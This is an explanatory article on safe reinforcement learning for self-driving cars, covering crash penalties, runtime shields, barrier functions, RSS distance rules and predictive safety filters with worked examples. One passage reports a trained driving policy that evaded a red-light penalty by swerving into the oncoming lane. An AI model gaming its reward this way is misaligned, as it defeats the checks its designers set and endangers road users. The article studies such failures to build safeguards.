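# Safe reinforcement learning for autonomous vehicles: runtime shields, interruption, and the step from simulation to the road

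## Why does a learned driver need a safety layer?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains software by trial and error. The software acts, receives a score for the result, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring higher total scores. In driving, RL produces a policy, which is a function (usually a neural network) that takes in what the vehicle observes and outputs an action such as braking or steering. This training does not prove that the action is safe, so engineers place a safety layer between the policy and the vehicle's controls. The layer can veto or change an action before the vehicle carries it out. Engineers also give people ways to interrupt the vehicle from outside.

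### One car behind another

For a car following another on a motorway, the action is how hard to accelerate or brake, and the state is the list of quantities on which that decision depends. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (Chen, Gong and Yang, 2025) describes a controller trained to drive the middle car of three. Its state has eight quantities: the distances to the cars in front and behind, and the speed and acceleration of all three cars.

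The reward is the number that the car receives after each action. *AEGIS* (2025), a study of human attention and driving software, includes a simple car-following reward based on the time gap, which is the time the following car needs to reach the spot where the car ahead is now. A gap of one to two seconds earns a reward equal to the gap. Any shorter or longer gap earns a negative reward, with a floor of −10. A gap of half a second scores −2 and a gap of three seconds scores −3, so this term alone penalizes tailgating less than hanging back, and a separate collision term has to correct for that.

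The policy maps each state to an action, and its performance is measured by its return, the sum of the rewards that follow. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. If the car decides ten times a second and γ is 0.99, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return, the average over everything the traffic might do.

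This setting is formally called a Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it by its states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, rewards and discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. Real traffic fits this assumption poorly because other drivers act on intentions that no sensor measures.

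Algorithms also differ in whose experience they can use. On-policy learning uses only experience that the current policy has gathered, while off-policy learning can also use experience from another source, such as an earlier version of the policy or a human driver. This difference matters when a safety layer or a person changes what the car does, because the experience then no longer comes from the policy alone.

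### Practice on the road

A policy has to try actions to find out what they lead to, and at first it has no basis for choosing among them. The simulated cars in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) began with random behaviour and crashed frequently. Poor driving can also last a long time. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) trained policies in a simulator called Gigaflow, where every road user runs the same policy and learns from the others' driving. In one test, blocked highway lanes forced the traffic into a single lane. Early policies left their lanes and crashed. After ten billion simulation steps, or about 3 million km, cars in the left lane still could not merge reliably. American drivers average roughly 829,000 km per police-reported crash, so a policy learning on public roads would have driven more than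 three times that distance without learning to merge reliably.

Gigaflow's full training run covered 1.6 billion km of simulated driving in under ten days on one eight-processor machine. Because training takes so much driving, almost nobody proposes to do it with real cars.

### What a crash penalty buys

Subtracting a large penalty from the return whenever the car crashes makes crashes rare but does not rule them out. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) explained why in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. If the penalty is r and a crash happens with probability p, crashes lower the average return by p times r. When that product is small, other gains can outweigh it.

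Suppose, for example, that a completed overtake earns a reward of +1, an abandoned one −1 and a crash −1,000. A cautious policy that completes 80% of its overtakes and never crashes averages 0.6. A bolder policy completes 90% of the overtakes that do not end in a crash. If it crashes less than about once in 5,000 overtakes, its average is still above 0.6, so training that maximises average reward will favour it over the cautious policy.

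A designer can raise the penalty for a crash, but holding crashes to one in a billion drives requires a penalty far larger than a billion. The algorithm estimates the average return from sampled drives, and the variance of those returns grows roughly as pr², where p is the probability of a crash and r is the size of the penalty. Here that variance exceeds a billion, even though every crash-free drive scores between −1 and 1. Nearly all samples contain no crash, and the rare one that does dominates the average. At that crash rate, the algorithm would also need about a billion drives, on average, to see one crash.

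Later theory looks more favourable to penalties. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats a crash as a state that the car never leaves and in which it pays a penalty C at every step. Under the paper's assumptions, every optimal policy takes only safe actions once

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest ordinary rewards, and H is the number of steps within which a doomed car must crash. With rewards between −1 and 1, γ at 0.99 and H at 50, a penalty just above 2.3 per step is enough. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, proved more generally that a sufficient finite penalty always exists and that a larger one does no harm to optimality, though engineers often cannot compute the minimum.

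These theorems are compatible with the 2016 argument. They describe the optimal policy, and the lemma behind the formula also assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues were concerned with what an algorithm can learn from a finite number of samples in partly random traffic. A trained network only approximates the optimal policy, and theorems about the optimal policy don't apply where the approximation is poor.

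In practice, designers have often set the penalty for crashing low. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined rewards from published research and could calculate the relevant scores for nine, including one from a racing game. Seven of the nine gave a higher score to a trip that ends in a crash halfway than to leaving the car parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as the team's rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17 would have been acceptable. Designers have a reason to keep the penalty low, because a heavy one early in training can teach the car that its best course is never to move. Knox and colleagues suggested starting with a light penalty and raising it to its true weight as the driving improves.

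Recent reward functions also trade safety against progress. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to run them on a real car. At 36 km/h, their largest penalty for hitting another vehicle equals the reward for reaching eight waypoints, although such a collision also ends the drive, so the policy loses any later reward. They tested two policies on three sets of routes in the CARLA simulator, and the one that was better at avoiding collisions was involved in 15 with other vehicles and one with a pedestrian. Other vehicles caused several of these, but in two the policy failed to yield at a four-way stop, and three more happened while it was using the oncoming lane to pass another vehicle.

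The same policy also learned to evade the red-light penalty. The simulator penalised a car for crossing a stop line on red, but the line spanned only the lane entering the junction, so the policy sometimes steered into the oncoming lane to get round it. Sisask and colleagues attributed about 16% of the 110 traffic-light violations they inspected to this behaviour. A heavier penalty for crossing the line would only increase the incentive to drive round it.

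Rewards can still achieve a lot. The finished Gigaflow policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents in simulation, well above the human figure. The setting was forgiving, though, because every other car ran the same policy, tuned for safety, and the team had turned down the random disturbances. In 44,097 short scenes built from recorded traffic, the policy had 187 collisions, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five of them both avoidable and the policy's fault. More varied training also helps, up to a point. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained without human examples caused a collision in 42.8% of test scenes after practice on 10 maps and in 3.2% after 10,000. With 50,000 maps the figure was 3.8%, a difference within the margin of error.

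### Three places to act

Constraints on expected cost act during training. Engineers take danger out of the reward and count it separately as a cost, and the algorithm then maximises return while keeping the average cost below a limit. Many methods do this with a Lagrange multiplier, in effect a penalty that the algorithm raises when the policy exceeds the limit and lowers when the policy is below it. The designer no longer has to guess the size of the penalty, but the limit still applies to an average. In *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) considered the remaining probability of unsafe states unacceptable for driving and added a second constraint on the states that the car explores in the short term. In *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving*,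 Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) adjusted training to reduce the conflict between efficiency and safety. They reported near-zero violations in simulated multi-lane traffic, though this improved result is still an average.

A shield checks each action at run time. It uses a model of how the situation can develop to block or replace any action after which a crash could become unavoidable. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, a shield can give formal guarantees both while the policy learns and after deployment, which neither penalties nor exploration can offer. The guarantee holds only if the model matches the actual situation. If the vision system misses a pedestrian, the shield will judge which actions are safe as if the road were empty. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had proposed a related design in which the learned part chooses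 a target speed, a position in the lane and which cars to let through, and a conventional planner turns those choices into a path under hard constraints that hold regardless of the reward.

The third remedy is human interruption, in which a driver brakes or takes the wheel, or a remote operator sends a stop command. It needs no formal model of traffic, but the person must notice the danger in time.

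Constraints on expected cost, shields and human overrides act at different points in the vehicle. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) feed perception software that locates the road and everything on it. Prediction estimates where other road users will go, planning picks a path, and the controls turn the path into steering and braking. Learned components can fill any of these stages; in the car-following example, the policy does the planning. Constraints on expected cost affect only the policy's trained weights, so they add no separate part to the vehicle. A shield sits between planning and the controls. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this arrangement in the company's automated trucks, where the planner proposes several paths and a layer named Guardrails checks them for collisions before the truck follows one. The company has a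 commercial interest in promoting its learned policy, but it adds that "even the smartest learning system isn't a safety case on its own". A human override acts last, through the pedals and wheel or over a radio link. A person in the driving seat also sees the road directly, whereas a shield that relies on the vehicle's perception is subject to its errors.

### Who is driving

How far we can rely on interruption for safety depends on whether anyone is watching. The industry's standard scale, from the engineering body SAE, runs from Level 0, with no driving automation, to Level 5, where the system can drive everywhere and in all conditions. Level 1 assists with either steering or speed, and Level 2 with both. At these levels the human is still the driver, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering" (PAVE, *Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). NHTSA, the American road safety regulator,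 makes the same distinction in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which treats Level 2 as driver assistance, requiring constant attention from the human, and Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems.

From Level 3 upwards, the system does all of the driving while it is engaged, so SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) counts crash avoidance as part of the system's task. A Level 3 car may still prompt a person on board to take over, and that person must be ready to respond. A Level 4 car must reach a safe state without such help, though only within a defined area or set of conditions. A remote operator may be able to help a driverless taxi with a blocked street but cannot be relied on to brake for a child half a second away, so the safety layer has to do it.

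Commercial developers mostly run RL in simulation, before release. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes such a training loop, and PlusAI trains its trucks similarly. A crash in simulation wastes some computing time. Safety during learning and safety after deployment are therefore separate questions, and evidence about one may be of little use in judging the other. Preventing crashes in a simulator protects people only if the protection carries over to the street. A policy that crashed often in training may still drive well on the road, provided that the simulator was realistic enough and an onboard system catches the remaining errors.

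## How does a shield work out which actions are safe?

A car heading for a cliff has to start braking well before the edge, so a safety layer that waits for a forbidden event will act too late. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) used this example in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* to explain why a shield must plan ahead. Before the car sets off, their method computes every state from which the car can still avoid harm. On the road, the shield only has to check whether an action keeps the car within that set.

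### A game against the surroundings

Engineers give the software two inputs, a safety specification and an abstraction. The specification sets out what must never happen, in a formal language called temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "at the next step". The abstraction is a simplified model of the car and its surroundings with a finite number of states. It can leave out anything irrelevant to the specification, and it needs no probabilities, but it has to include everything the surroundings could do.

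The software combines the two into a game. One player picks the car's actions, and the other, called the environment, decides everything outside the car's control, such as whether the driver in front brakes. The car loses if the game reaches a forbidden state. The safe set, which Alshiekh and colleagues call the winning region, contains the states from which the car can stay out of forbidden states forever, whatever the environment does.

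A specification can also cover timing. In one example from the 2017 paper, a 100-litre water tank must never overflow or run dry, and its inlet valve must hold each setting for at least three seconds. Up to two litres a second can flow in. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because another six could flow in before the valve may close again.

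### Working backwards from a wall

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall, with g empty cells in between. At each step it can raise its speed v by one, keep it, or lower it by one, and it then moves as many cells as its new speed. It crashes if that is more than g.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes how to find the safe set by working backwards from the forbidden states. The first round marks as dangerous every state in which the car hits the wall even at the slowest available speed, v − 1. At speed 4, these are the states with two or fewer empty cells. The second round adds the states from which every choice leads to a crash or to a state already marked. For example, a car at speed 4 with four empty cells can brake to 3 and miss the wall on that move, but it then has only one empty cell left and cannot avoid a crash. The rounds continue until one adds nothing. If the car's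 top speed is 4, this happens after three rounds. The table shows the fewest empty cells at which a state is still unmarked.

| Speed | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The last column equals v(v−1)/2, the distance the car covers if it brakes as hard as it can: (v−1) + (v−2) + … + 1. A state is therefore safe if g ≥ v(v−1)/2.

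Suppose a car is moving at speed 2 with five empty cells ahead. Speed 3 would leave two cells, but the car would need three to stop, so the shield blocks it, even though the crash would come only on the third step. The shield allows speed 2, which leaves three cells when the car needs one, and speed 1, which leaves four when it needs none.

A wall doesn't move, but other road users do. When the environment can act too, a state is dangerous if the environment has a harmful reply to every action the car might take. If D₀ is the set of forbidden states, each round computes

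D_{k+1} = D_k ∪ {s : for every action a, some environment move leads from s to a state in D_k}

The safe set is whatever remains once D stops growing. Finding it takes time proportional to the size of the graph of states and moves.

Suppose the road is icy and a moving car may slide one cell further than it intended. The car then needs two empty cells instead of one at speed 2, and five instead of three at speed 3. With four empty cells and a speed of 2, the dry-road shield lets the car hold its speed, while the icy-road shield makes it brake.

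Late information has a similar effect. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, computed shields to prevent collisions with one other car whose position arrives with a delay. The longer the delay, the earlier the shield intervened, even when the other driver behaved well, because it had to allow for the worst that the other car could have done in the meantime.

### Offering a list or correcting a choice

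A shield can apply the safe set in two ways. A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, which in the wall example contains speeds 1 and 2. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, lets the policy choose first and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. If the policy picks speed 3, the shield changes it to 1 or 2. In the basic version, the shield can substitute any safe action, but the policy can also submit a ranking of actions, and the shield then takes the highest-ranked safe one.

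Pre-shielding needs a learning algorithm that accepts such a list. The software tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supplies the list as a mask, a row of yes-or-no values, one for each action. A post-shield works with any finished policy, even if its developers never planned for one. If a post-shield is used during training, however, its corrections can disturb what the policy learns.

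### What the proof covers

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that, while a shield of either kind is active, no policy can violate the specification if the car starts in the safe set and its surroundings do only what the abstraction allows. Under the same conditions, the shield always leaves at least one action available. The proof makes no assumption about how the policy chooses actions, so it applies to a policy that acts at random as much as to a trained one.

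They also proved that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some world that fits the abstraction and the events so far, a violation could follow no matter what the car did next.

Both results depend on the abstraction. The dry-road shield, for example, treats speed 2 with one empty cell as safe, but on ice the car could slide into the wall even while braking. If the abstraction is too coarse, the shield blocks harmless actions. Suppose it records distance only in bands of five cells. For a car nine cells from the wall, the shield would have to allow for a distance of only five, so it would block an increase from speed 2 to speed 3 even though nine cells leave plenty of room.

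If the surroundings do something that the abstraction excludes, the proof no longer applies. The original construction then counts the game as won, and the shield blocks nothing from that point on. A real car needs a fallback controller for this case. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests taking a preset action such as braking, or allowing only the least risky action, whenever the system leaves the safe set.

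In the 2017 paper's driving test, a simulated car circled a block, moving three pixels per step. The shield's only input was which sides of the car had a wall within 60 pixels, and it took two seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the simulation. There was no other traffic and the simulator reported the car's position exactly, so the test is weak evidence of how a shield would perform on real roads.

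### Accepting a small risk

On a real road, a shield that guards against every possible event may have to block every action. Another driver could swerve across the lane at any moment, so the only way to rule out a collision would be to stay away from traffic. Probabilistic shields instead allow actions that carry a small risk. An early example, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), used probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely a model is to reach a forbidden state.

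In the version that *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes, engineers choose a horizon of h steps and a threshold ε. Let p_h(s) be the lowest probability of harm within h steps that any policy could achieve from state s. It is 1 in a forbidden state and, with no steps left, 0 in any other. Otherwise

p_h(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p_{h−1}(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The shield allows an action if the sum for that action is at most ε. The horizon has to be finite because, over unlimited time, even a very unlikely event will eventually happen.

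Suppose each move on the icy road has a 1% chance of a slide. With four empty cells and a speed of 2, holding speed leads to a crash only if the car slides on this step and also on the next, when it brakes. The probability of that is one in 10,000. A shield with a threshold of one in 1,000 therefore allows the car to hold its speed, which the worst-case shield blocks.

Even a small threshold can change behaviour a lot. In a simulated drone delivery with gusts of wind, a shield with a threshold of zero sent the drone on a long detour around a building. With a threshold of 3%, the drone could fly between buildings, a little further from the walls than it would have without a shield.

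### What a risk limit guarantees

The threshold in these shields applies to each decision separately and doesn't limit the total risk. If an action has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a crash and a safe option will be available afterwards, the shield allows it, and allows it again at the next step. A policy that takes this risk 1,000 times has a 63% chance of crashing.

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) showed that this can happen in practice. They tested a related type of shield, which blocks an action only if it raises the risk too far above that of the safest choice. In a simulated power-management task with a limit of 1%, the shield blocked nothing, so the risk was 47.9%, the same as without a shield.

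They also proved that for any limit between 0 and 1, there are models in which no shield can enforce the limit and still leave every safe policy alone. With a limit of zero, a shield can do both. Suppose a car is equally likely to arrive at junction A or junction B. At either one it can wait safely, or pull out and crash, and the overall limit on crashes is 50%. A policy that pulls out at only one of the junctions is within the limit, but a policy that pulls out at both always crashes. When the car arrives at A, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done at B. If the shield lets the car pull out at both junctions, a policy that does so will exceed the limit. If it blocks the move at either one, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit.

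One solution is to decide in advance, for example by allowing the car to pull out at A and never at B. Heck and colleagues call a shield saturated if it respects the limit and allowing any further policy would break it. They used logs of a policy's choices to build shields that come close to this ideal. In a simulated drone delivery with a 20% limit, a worst-case shield allowed 21% of the choices of a policy that ignored safety, while the shield built from logs allowed 66% and kept the risk at the limit. When the policy acted at random in the same task, the shield built from logs allowed no more of its choices than the worst-case shield did. Every shield they timed could make at least about 700 checks a second, which is fast enough for driving, but the largest model had only 87,000 states.

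### Probabilities nobody knows exactly

These calculations need the true probabilities, which nobody has for traffic. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimated each probability from samples as an interval instead of a single value. Their shield assumes the least favourable probabilities within these intervals. It guarantees, at a confidence level of 95% in their tests, that the probability of a violation stays below the chosen limit.

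In small simulated tasks, including a version of Pac-Man, these shields stayed within the limit. Shields based on single best estimates often broke it when samples were few or moderate in number. With too little data, however, the intervals were so wide that no shield could meet the limit, and with somewhat more data the shield was safe but limited the agent's reward.

Samples can't show that an outcome never happens, which is a harder problem for driving. If an outcome never occurs in 20,000 trials of an action, a 95% interval for its probability still extends to about one in 5,400. The method therefore needs either a complete list of each action's possible outcomes or an assumed minimum probability for any outcome that can occur. On a road, a critical event, such as a child running out between parked cars, could be both missing from the list and rarer than the assumed minimum.

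Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, their shield admits every safe policy. This is consistent with the impossibility result because their policy must also choose, with each action, how to divide its remaining risk among the states that might follow. In the junction example, it would have to assign its risk to A or B before reaching either, which gives the shield information that the other shields lack.

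Other methods enlarge the safe set or do without a model. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) starts with a safe set and enlarges it only when the larger set passes a certification test. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces the model with a critic, a neural network that learns to predict future costs. Its guarantee limits the expected cost to the budget plus 2Δ/(1−γ), where Δ is the critic's largest error and γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, an error of 0.01 adds 2 to the limit. If a crash costs 1 and ends the drive, the total cost can't exceed 1, so a limit above 2 rules out nothing. The method mostly stayed within its budget in simulated robot tasks, but this experimental result is much weaker than the proof for a known model.

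### Safe but stuck

A car that stays parked satisfies almost any safety specification, but it never arrives. The requirement that a car eventually arrives is of a different kind, called a liveness property. No finite stretch of driving can violate it, since the car might still arrive later, so a shield has no definite moment to step in. However, a shield can block actions that would make arrival impossible, such as running down the battery far from a charger.

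Progress can also stop when an assumption fails. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues studied this with a simulated mine pump. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, and the original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they did, no action satisfied both rules. A shield that enforced both rules succeeded in every training run and failed in every test where the assumption broke.

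Their solution detects the broken assumption and rewrites the specification while the system is running, here so that the pump has to run only when there is no methane. With this repair, the system met the revised rules in all the tests. The shield keeps progress possible but does not force the policy to make any. Guaranteeing that high water would eventually clear also required a new assumption, that methane will repeatedly be absent for two steps in a row.

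A similar conflict would arise on the road if a lorry were parked in the only lane, beside a solid line. The car would have to wait, perhaps for hours, unless somebody relaxed the rule against crossing the line. Automatic repair makes that decision in software and pauses the policy's normal operation while doing so. This may be acceptable for a car that has already stopped, but a car at motorway speed would need something else to drive it during the pause.

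### Why a full street is too large

All of these methods depend on computing a safe set, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of road users, which researchers call the state-explosion problem. Suppose a model uses 100 positions and 10 speeds for each vehicle, which is coarse even for a single lane. One vehicle has 1,000 states, two have a million, three have a billion and ten have 10³⁰. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the best current methods can handle billions of states, so this model would reach their limit at around three vehicles. The backward computation takes time proportional to the size of the graph, so that time also grows exponentially as vehicles are added.

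Published examples are small. *Towards Responsible AI* reported computing times of 1.5 to 167 seconds for scenes with two cars and delayed information. That is fast enough for a shield that engineers compute once in advance, but too slow for one that must be recomputed whenever a new road user appears.

Leaving out irrelevant features such as the car's destination makes the model smaller. Another approach is to split the problem into parts. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2023), a survey, describes work that divided a grid world into regions with a separate shield for each, which raised the number of robots from two to four. For systems that can observe only part of their surroundings, *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) computes shields for parts of a model and combines them.

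For a line of cars, *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) gives each car its own shield. A car can't prevent the one behind from hitting it, so its shield relies on a guarantee from the shield of the car behind. This makes a line of ten cars manageable, but it only works if every car that matters has a shield. On a public road, the driver behind is usually a person who has given no such guarantee. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also tests a line of cars. The default version of this test has three cars, one of them outside the system's control, with speeds from 0 to 2 and gaps of up to 20.

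A finer grid multiplies the number of states, as extra vehicles do. With three vehicles, halving the step size for both position and speed produces 64 times as many states. This growth is a strong reason to filter steering and braking with methods that treat motion as continuous.

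## How is steering and braking filtered in continuous motion?

A car changes speed and direction smoothly, so engineers can describe its safe set with formulas instead of listing every state. Each extra vehicle adds only a few inequalities to check. The four main methods are control barrier functions, the distance rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), reachability analysis and predictive safety filters.

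The first two are simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 30 m behind another car doing 15 m/s in the same lane, and the policy chooses to accelerate.

### A limit on how fast the margin shrinks

A control barrier function gives every state a safety margin, h, which is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, studied filters that enforce a condition on this margin. In its simplest form, the condition is

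ḣ ≥ −γh

where ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes and γ is a positive constant, the decay rate. A large margin may shrink quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of shrinking also approaches zero, and at the boundary the margin may not shrink at all. A margin that starts at h₀ is still at least h₀e^(−γt) after t seconds, so it never becomes negative.

Some earlier methods never let the margin shrink, so a car 200 m behind another could not have closed the gap. Ames and colleagues also proved a converse: if a system never leaves a closed and bounded safe set, its margin satisfies a condition of this kind, with some increasing function of h in place of γh.

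For the two cars, a simple margin is h = d − 1.4v, where d is the gap in metres and v is the speed of the car behind. It is positive while that car is more than 1.4 seconds behind the other. Here h is 30 − 28, or 2 m. The gap shrinks by 5 m every second, and an acceleration of a reduces the margin by a further 1.4a per second. With γ at 0.5 per second, the condition becomes

−5 − 1.4a ≥ −0.5 × 2

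so a can be at most −2.9 m/s². The filter replaces the policy's acceleration with the nearest permitted value, which is braking at 2.9 m/s². If the car ahead holds its speed and the policy keeps trying to accelerate, the filtered car settles at 15 m/s, about 21 m behind.

With steering as well as braking, the filter has to find the nearest permitted combination of the two. In many vehicle models the controls enter the equations linearly, and each safety condition is then a linear inequality. The filter solves a quadratic program:

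minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to Au ≤ b

Here u is the list of controls, and each row of A and b expresses one safety condition or physical limit. Computers solve small problems of this type quickly. Ames and colleagues reported that related controllers ran 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on model cars.

Finding a suitable margin is harder. The gap d cannot be used directly because its rate of change depends only on the two speeds, so the inequality contains no acceleration for the filter to adjust. Engineers can instead treat ḣ + γh as a new margin and apply the condition again. Ames and colleagues offered a different construction for such cases, but it assumed unlimited controls, and they left the case of limited brakes and steering open.

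### A distance for the worst reasonable stop

RSS comes from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, began with the worst that the car ahead could reasonably do, which is to brake suddenly at a rate b_max. The car behind needs a response time ρ to react, and may be accelerating at up to a_max until then. After that it brakes at b_min or harder. The smallest safe gap is

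d_min = vρ + ½a_max·ρ² + (v + a_max·ρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

where v is the speed of the car behind and v_f that of the car ahead. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. The first two terms are the distance covered during the response time. The third is the braking distance from the higher speed reached by then, and the last is the distance in which the car ahead stops.

With a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of up to 3 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the car behind and 8 m/s² for the car ahead, the required gap is 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 14.1, or about 54 m. The actual gap is 30 m, which is dangerous under RSS, so the car behind must make what the paper calls a proper response. It may still accelerate at up to 3 m/s² for the first half second after the gap becomes unsafe, but must then brake at 4 m/s² or harder until the gap is safe again.

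If the car had been closing at a steady 5 m/s, the gap would have become unsafe almost five seconds ago, so the half second would have long passed. The half second would still apply if the other car had only just cut in. Once braking starts, about 1.3 seconds is enough if the car ahead holds its speed.

The proof that this behaviour prevents rear-end collisions uses induction. Before any collision, the gap must become unsafe. From that moment, the car responds as the distance formula assumes, so either it stops in time or the gap becomes safe again. The same argument applies to the next unsafe moment. The proof holds as long as the car ahead doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max.

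RSS takes little computation because the car works out a limit on its acceleration for each nearby road user separately and obeys the strictest one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the rules so that these limits could never contradict each other. For example, if a car also had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

For cars driving towards each other, the safe gap is the sum of both stopping distances. If the second car were coming the other way at 15 m/s, and each braked at 4 m/s² after the same response time, the safe gap would be 110 m.

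RSS is designed so that a car never causes a crash and leaves room for reasonable mistakes by others. The car can still be in a crash, because other drivers can steer into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also wrote rules for cutting in, right of way and places with poor visibility.

### Why the two answers differ

Both methods reject the acceleration, but for different reasons. The 1.4-second margin depends only on the current gap and speed. If the car ahead brakes, the barrier filter brakes harder as the gap closes, and its guarantee assumes the brakes can deliver whatever deceleration the inequality requires. RSS accounts for the limits of the brakes in advance.

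Suppose the car ahead now brakes at 8 m/s². It stops after 14 m, which leaves the car behind 44 m to stop. Braking at 4 m/s², the car behind needs 50 m, so it would hit the other car at about 7 m/s even if it reacted instantly. The barrier's guarantee is therefore false from the start for a car with such weak brakes. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² needs only 25 m.

The constants matter as much as the choice of method:

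| Rule and setting | Result at a gap of 30 m |
|---|---|
| Barrier, decay rate 0.5 per second | Brake at 2.9 m/s² or harder |
| Barrier, decay rate 3 per second | Accelerate at up to 0.7 m/s² |
| RSS, own braking 4 m/s² (needs 54 m) | Brake at 4 m/s² or harder |
| RSS, own braking 7 m/s² (needs 29 m) | Accelerate freely |

The last row follows because RSS lets a car at a safe distance use any acceleration within its physical limits (*Slow Down, Move Over*, 2023). RSS therefore switches abruptly between no restriction and a prescribed response, while a barrier tightens gradually. According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), the prescribed responses can be harsh on passengers and waste fuel, so it is better if the car rarely needs them.

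The following car cannot determine exactly how hard the car ahead can brake. A very high b_max covers almost every case but makes driving extremely defensive. As b_max grows without limit, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which raises the required gap here to 68 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that regulation should set these values and vary them for wet or icy roads.

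### Every place another car could be

Reachability analysis computes all the positions a road user could occupy at each future moment. If the car ahead can brake or accelerate at up to 8 m/s², its rear bumper could be anywhere on a 1.3 m stretch of road after 0.4 s, and on a 32 m stretch after 2 s. The analysis also includes sideways movement, so it can allow for a lane change that a rule about braking in one lane would miss.

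Exact reachable sets are too hard to compute for realistic vehicles. Wang and Althoff's *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis* uses simpler models whose sets enclose the true ones. One model limits only a vehicle's acceleration. Another keeps it in permitted lanes and forbids reversing, and a third assumes that certain vehicles keep a safe distance from the automated car. The software predicts that a vehicle will stay within the region that all three models allow. If the vehicle breaks an assumed rule, the software relaxes or drops that assumption.

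The software then computes where the automated car itself can go. If R_k is the set of states it could be in at step k, the next set is

R_{k+1} = {f(x, u) : x in R_k, u a possible control, and no overlap with O_{k+1}}

where f is the model of the car's motion and O_{k+1} is the area that other road users could occupy at the next step. Repeating this produces a corridor through the traffic. If the models really do enclose everything the others might do, a car that stays inside a suitable corridor cannot hit them.

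### A safe plan in reserve

A predictive safety filter accepts an action only if a complete safe plan can still follow it. If the policy's own plan is unsafe, the filter looks for the closest safe one:

minimise Σ ‖u_k − u_policy,k‖²

subject to four conditions. The plan must follow the model of the car's motion, respect its physical limits, avoid every area that others could occupy, and end in the safe set. Because of the last condition, a plan of a few seconds can protect the car indefinitely. If the filter finds no new plan at the next step, the car carries on with the old one, which ends in a state from which it can remain safe.

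Wang and Althoff built a filter of this form on top of their reachability analysis. The policy proposes two seconds of driving at a time, and every 0.4 seconds the filter searches for the plan closest to the proposal that stays within the corridor. At the end of the plan, the car must be able to stop behind the vehicle in front even if that vehicle makes an emergency stop.

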